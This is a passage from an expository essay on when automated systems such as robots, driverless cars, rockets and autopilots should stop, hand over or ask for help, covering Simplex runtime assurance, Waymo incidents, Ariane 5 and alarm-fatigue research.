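*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the boundary precisely. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. An admissible state is also recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A robot speeding towards the edge of a loading dock may still be in an admissible state when it is too late to stop, so the decision module has to act while the robot can still stop.

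Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 2 m to stop. The module makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the learned controller could accelerate at 1 m/s². The robot would travel 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s, from which it needs another 2.205 m to stop. The module must therefore brake if the edge is less than 2.41 m away.

This boundary depends on the engineers' model. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the stopping distance doubles to 4 m and the module switches too late. The boundary also covers safety but not general competence. A robot that carries a parcel to the wrong bay at a safe speed never leaves the recoverable set, so the module does not intervene.

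Within those limits, the design has worked with learned controllers. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used it in a case study where neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. It checks safety while the system is running, so engineers don't have to prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report that their version stayed safe when they injected faults, and when the main controller was a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

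Jäger and colleagues also note that the learned controller can operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover, so a cautious estimate of that region causes needless switches to the backup. In the traditional design, the backup then stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it after it issues unsafe commands.

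### A written domain for driverless cars

Driverless cars use a broader kind of boundary called an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the manufacturer intends the vehicle to operate safely. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft United Nations regulation required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The working group postponed a common taxonomy for describing these domains, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

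A vehicle needs more than a written operating domain to make it stop when it leaves that domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes what has to work when an automated truck does this.

1. The truck correctly classifies the current conditions, such as the weather.
2. It compares them with the permitted conditions and recognises that it has left the domain.
3. It carries out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk.

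This describes the structure of a safety argument, not the results of a truck test. A 2026 incident shows why the later steps matter even when a system detects a hazard. On 20 April, an empty Waymo robotaxi encountered a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Fox Business's *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the company's vehicles could slow down after detecting standing water but fail to stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

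Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, adding to the written conditions after a failure had exposed a gap in them. Other recalls involved conditions that people had already marked on the road. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that robotaxis had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo later issued two recalls on the same day, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. These recalls don't establish a failure rate, and Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week.

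A vehicle can also fail while every written condition holds. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the boundaries of an ODD don't always match those of the data that matter to a learned component. Developers often use machine learning because they can't specify a task completely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the resulting gaps as regions inside the ODD that the learned model does not adequately represent. The wet bottle is in such a gap in the grasping robot's much smaller domain.

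One way to narrow the mismatch is to learn the conditions and then write them down. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses training data to find where an object detector is reliable, and expresses the result as a readable specification. Engineers can inspect this boundary as they would a hand-written one, although it can't include a condition that nobody recorded in the data.

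### Asking someone else to decide

A robot can also ask for help when it reaches its limits. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
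2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction on 400 example scenarios in which people have labelled the correct step. This limits how often the correct step is missing from the remaining options, but not how often needless questions are asked. With a target of 85%, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 both led to correct plans in 87% of cases, but GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% and PaLM 2 in 67%.

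| Real-robot test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with help | Task completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Kitchen tasks | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

In the kitchen, KnowNo reached its target for correct plans but completed only 76% of tasks. Its guarantee assumes that the language model receives an accurate description of the objects, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. It also assumes that new scenarios resemble those used to set the threshold. If the only bottle on the counter is wet, the instruction is still clear, so the robot would probably not ask for help before dropping it.

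*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder version of the problem. At every step, an agent must decide whether to act or let an expert take control, and it can take control back later. The agent trains without the expert, then faces changed conditions. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench, reduces the agent's reward whenever the expert acts.

One study compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask for help, in 19 simulated environments that included mazes, video games and robot tasks. Some methods had the agent ask when its confidence was low, others when an observation looked unfamiliar. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a frequency chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The confidence-based methods significantly outperformed the detector of unfamiliar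 observations in 10 environments, which is further evidence that unfamiliarity is a poor indicator of incompetence.

Training a neural network to make the handover decision using the real expert and test conditions improved performance substantially in 10 environments. A deployed agent would not have that information in advance, but the result suggests that a single confidence threshold is too simple a rule.

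Danesh and colleagues chose a threshold without the expert by simulating the handover in the training environment, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. This usually selected a threshold almost as good as one chosen under the real test conditions. But the simulated novice has to be about as weak as the real agent will be in the new conditions, so someone must estimate in advance how badly the real agent will do there.

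## When is stopping worse than carrying on?

Stopping is a safe response to an error only if the task can wait or something else can take over. On 4 June 1996, both guidance units on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down about 30 seconds after liftoff. The rocket could not wait for guidance and had no backup left, so it swerved, broke up and exploded.

### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces how the flight failed. The rocket had two guidance units, called inertial reference systems, with the same hardware and software. They measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used data from one unit to steer the engine nozzles, while the other ran alongside it as a backup.

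1. The backup unit calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. Its software tried to convert this number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
2. The unit followed its specification, which required it to report a failure, save a record of the error and shut down its processor.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit made the same error and also shut down.
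4. The main computer couldn't switch to the backup, which had already stopped. The active unit was now sending diagnostic information, and the main computer treated it as flight data.
5. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of flight, and the force of the air tore it apart.

The calculation that failed was part of a function that aligned the units before launch, and it had no purpose after lift-off. On the earlier Ariane 4, this function kept running briefly so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need the extra running time, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.

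The developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, believing those values could not get too large. They were wrong about the horizontal velocity variable, and nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory.

This fail-stop design guarded against random hardware faults, but the failure came from a design error that both units shared. The board concluded that both units were still healthy when they switched off, and that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". It recommended that no sensor should stop sending best-effort data.

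Best-effort data can be dangerous too. A damaged sensor that kept sending plausible but wrong readings would be failing silently. One solution is to send estimates marked as suspect, but this works only if the receiving program checks the mark. On flight 501, the active unit had declared a failure, but the main computer still used the unit's diagnostic output to steer.

The board also pointed out that the units' specification did not state their operating limits. If it had, engineers could have seen that the new trajectory was outside the range the software could handle before launch, when stopping would have done little harm.

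### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped to request help, and videos showed them at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Fortune (2025) reported that some had stopped in the middle and that other drivers had to swerve around them.

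According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they have made the safest choice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker gives advice and does not take control of the car. On the day of the power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

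ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, though one car could account for several of these. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

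Such a backlog can grow quickly. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a remote team can answer ten requests a minute. It can keep up with five a minute, but if an outage raises the rate to 15, the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front.

The backup failed for a similar reason to Ariane 5's. The outage that made the cars ask for help also overloaded the people meant to provide it. One car waiting for advice on a quiet evening causes little trouble, but hundreds waiting at once can block a city's main roads. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the government should require backup remote operations for such emergencies.

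The explanation of the backlog comes from Waymo, and outsiders can't fully check it. When state regulators asked for the number of stalled cars and a timeline, Waymo's representative declined, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith speculates about other contributors, including lost wireless connections and poor management of the queue. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which the team freed them may have mattered.

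Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a lane of traffic has stopped safely. Industry standards classify a car as highly automated (level 4) only if it can reach a "minimal risk condition" without a person's help. Smith says a car that waits for advice in an active lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs in level 3 instead.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the number of stops, but a car that asks for confirmation less often also gives people fewer chances to correct its mistakes. Carrying on can be dangerous too. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo said the order followed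 recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

### Weighing a stop against a silent failure

C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should stop instead of guessing in research on character recognition, published in 1957 and 1970. A machine that reads handwritten characters can either name a character or reject it and leave it to a person. In its simplest form, Chow's rule is to stop when

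p × L > c

An agent should stop when pL > c, where p is the probability that the attempt will fail, L is the loss from an unnoticed failure, and c is the loss from stopping. If L is 10 and c is 1, the agent should stop whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. If c is 5, it should stop only above 50%.

The same costs can be applied to the two invented delivery agents, each of which faced 1,000 tasks.

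| Agent | Silent failures | Stops | Total cost if a stop costs 1 | Total cost if a stop costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authored agent | 70 | 300 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Learned policy | 150 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The hand-written agent has a lower total penalty than the learned policy when the penalty for a stop is below about 2.67, or 27% of the penalty for a silent failure. Above that, the learned policy has the lower total.

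Even when a stop counts as a loss of 5, the authored agent did better by refusing 300 tasks than it would have by attempting them. Of those refusals, 240 were correct, so a refused task had an 80% chance of failing and an expected loss of 8. If the agent had attempted all 300 and failed silently on those 240, its total loss would have risen from 2,200 to 3,100. The learned policy has a lower total loss in this case because it can do more of the tasks.

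For the learned policy, a confidence threshold may not be worth using. In the earlier example, 27% of the 300 tasks it refused would have failed, so the expected loss from attempting them was about 2.67 per task. Refusing them all saves money if each stop costs 1 but wastes it if each stop costs 5. A rule that refuses only the tasks most likely to fail might still help.

Chow's rule depends on a good estimate of p, which many agents don't have. In coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% chance of success on average, but it succeeded on 22% of tasks. With a loss of 10 per failure, the forecast implies an expected loss of 0.1 per task, while the actual success rate implies 7.8.

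The harm done by stopping, c, can also change with the circumstances. In San Francisco, each waiting car lengthened the queue, so a rule applied to one car at a time would have underestimated c. On Ariane 5, shutting down both units destroyed the rocket, which was also the worst that carrying on could have done. When c equals L, stopping is not worthwhile at any probability of failure below 100%.

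### How long a silent failure lasts

The loss from a silent failure depends partly on how long it takes someone to notice. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected 36 publicly documented incidents from sources such as court records, regulators and company reports. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

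The median time to detection was 72 hours. It was two hours for infrastructure failures, such as a server running out of memory, which ordinary monitoring usually catches. For five incidents in which the evaluation system itself was at fault, it was 30 days.

These figures are a weak guide to how often AI systems fail silently. The sample is small, and it favours severe failures because those are more likely to reach a court or a newspaper. Bajaj alone labelled the incidents. A second engineer checked 20 of them and agreed every time, but only about the type of failure. Silent failures take longer to detect partly by definition, because "silent" includes failures discovered weeks or months later. No dataset of this kind can include undiscovered failures.

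Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, was conventional hand-written software. It produced false discrepancies in branch accounts, which contributed to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices. The Post Office treated Horizon's output as correct for years, which shows that hand-written software can fail silently for a long time.

A delay in noticing silent failures can change which of the two delivery agents is preferable. Suppose a stop costs 5, but silent failures go unnoticed for so long that each costs 20 instead of 10. The authored agent then costs 2,900 in total and the learned policy costs 3,000, so the authored agent is slightly cheaper even though its stops are expensive.

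### When most alarms are false

The calculations so far assume that someone responds to every alarm. People may stop responding if most alarms are false, which is common when real failures are rare.

Suppose a detector monitors 1,000 deliveries, ten of which will fail. It catches nine of the ten and raises false alarms on 99 (10%) of the other 990. The dispatcher receives 108 alarms, of which only nine, or one in 12, are real.

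In a 1995 laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real. If the dispatcher did the same and couldn't tell which alarms were real, she would act on fewer than one of the nine detected failures on average.

Field evidence is more mixed. In a 2015 study at a children's hospital, Bonafide and colleagues used video to time nurses' responses to monitor alarms. Nurses responded more slowly when, in the previous two hours, the patient's monitor had produced more alarms that needed no action. The study was observational, so these alarms may not have caused the whole delay. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined alerts that warn US air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Nearly half were false, but controllers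 at centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond.

One likely reason for the difference is that controllers can check an alert against their own radar display, and they often act before the alert appears. The laboratory participants had much less independent information. An alarm with evidence, such as an image of the object a robot is struggling to grip, may therefore remain useful even if it is often wrong.

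The reliability of a stop matters in the same way. Someone who handles stops from both invented delivery agents has more reason to investigate those from the hand-written agent, because they are more often correct. A stopped agent is harder to ignore than a warning light, because the parcel doesn't move until somebody acts. But a dispatcher who sees too many needless stops might start approving them without looking.

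### Taking over from an automated driver

A person who receives a signal also needs time to understand the situation. Researchers can study this safely in driving simulators, where they can make the automation fail with or without a warning.

In a 1997 experiment by Stanton, Young and McCaulder, 12 people drove a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. When the system failed to do this, four of them hit the other car. The study is too small to give a reliable crash rate, but it shows that a driver watching the road can still respond too late to a silent failure.

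In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers tended to take over from automation sooner when they heard or felt a request to do so than when they received only a visual request or none. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

The warning has to come early enough for the driver to respond well. In a 2013 study, Gold and colleagues asked drivers to take over a simulated car either five or seven seconds before it reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted faster but generally made worse decisions. A car that stops driving the moment it detects a problem can therefore fail loudly and still leave its driver too little time to decide well.

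In these experiments, researchers decide which failures to announce. A real car can announce only the failures it detects, so the benefit of warnings in a simulator is an upper limit on what a detector could provide. A detector that misses half of the failures doesn't help with those, and drivers who have learned to wait for its warnings may respond to the missed failures even more slowly.

### Automation that compensates without telling anyone

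An automated system can also keep working correctly while it gets closer to failure. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman gives an example in his 1990 paper *The "Problem" with Automation*. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot compensated. The crew knew about the engine, but they did not realise how much the autopilot was correcting to keep the aircraft level. When it could no longer compensate, the aircraft rolled and dived about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

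Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had given the controls to the first officer instead. The first officer would have felt the aircraft pulling to one side and probably mentioned that it needed more and more correction. The captain could then have dealt with the problem with plenty of time left. Norman concludes that the lack of feedback was at fault and that removing the autopilot was not the answer.

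Until the aircraft rolled, the autopilot had not failed, loudly or silently. Its corrections were keeping the aircraft on course, so a check for wrong outputs would have found nothing. A warning system would have had to report how close the autopilot was to its limit.

Norman recommends continuous feedback that operators can notice without responding to an alarm. He acknowledges that this is hard to design, because people will ignore a machine that comments on every small correction. A delivery truck's display could show how much fuel remains beyond what the planned route requires. If that margin shrank at every stop, the dispatcher could check for a leak while the truck still had enough fuel to reach the depot, before the planner's fuel condition failed and left it at the roadside.
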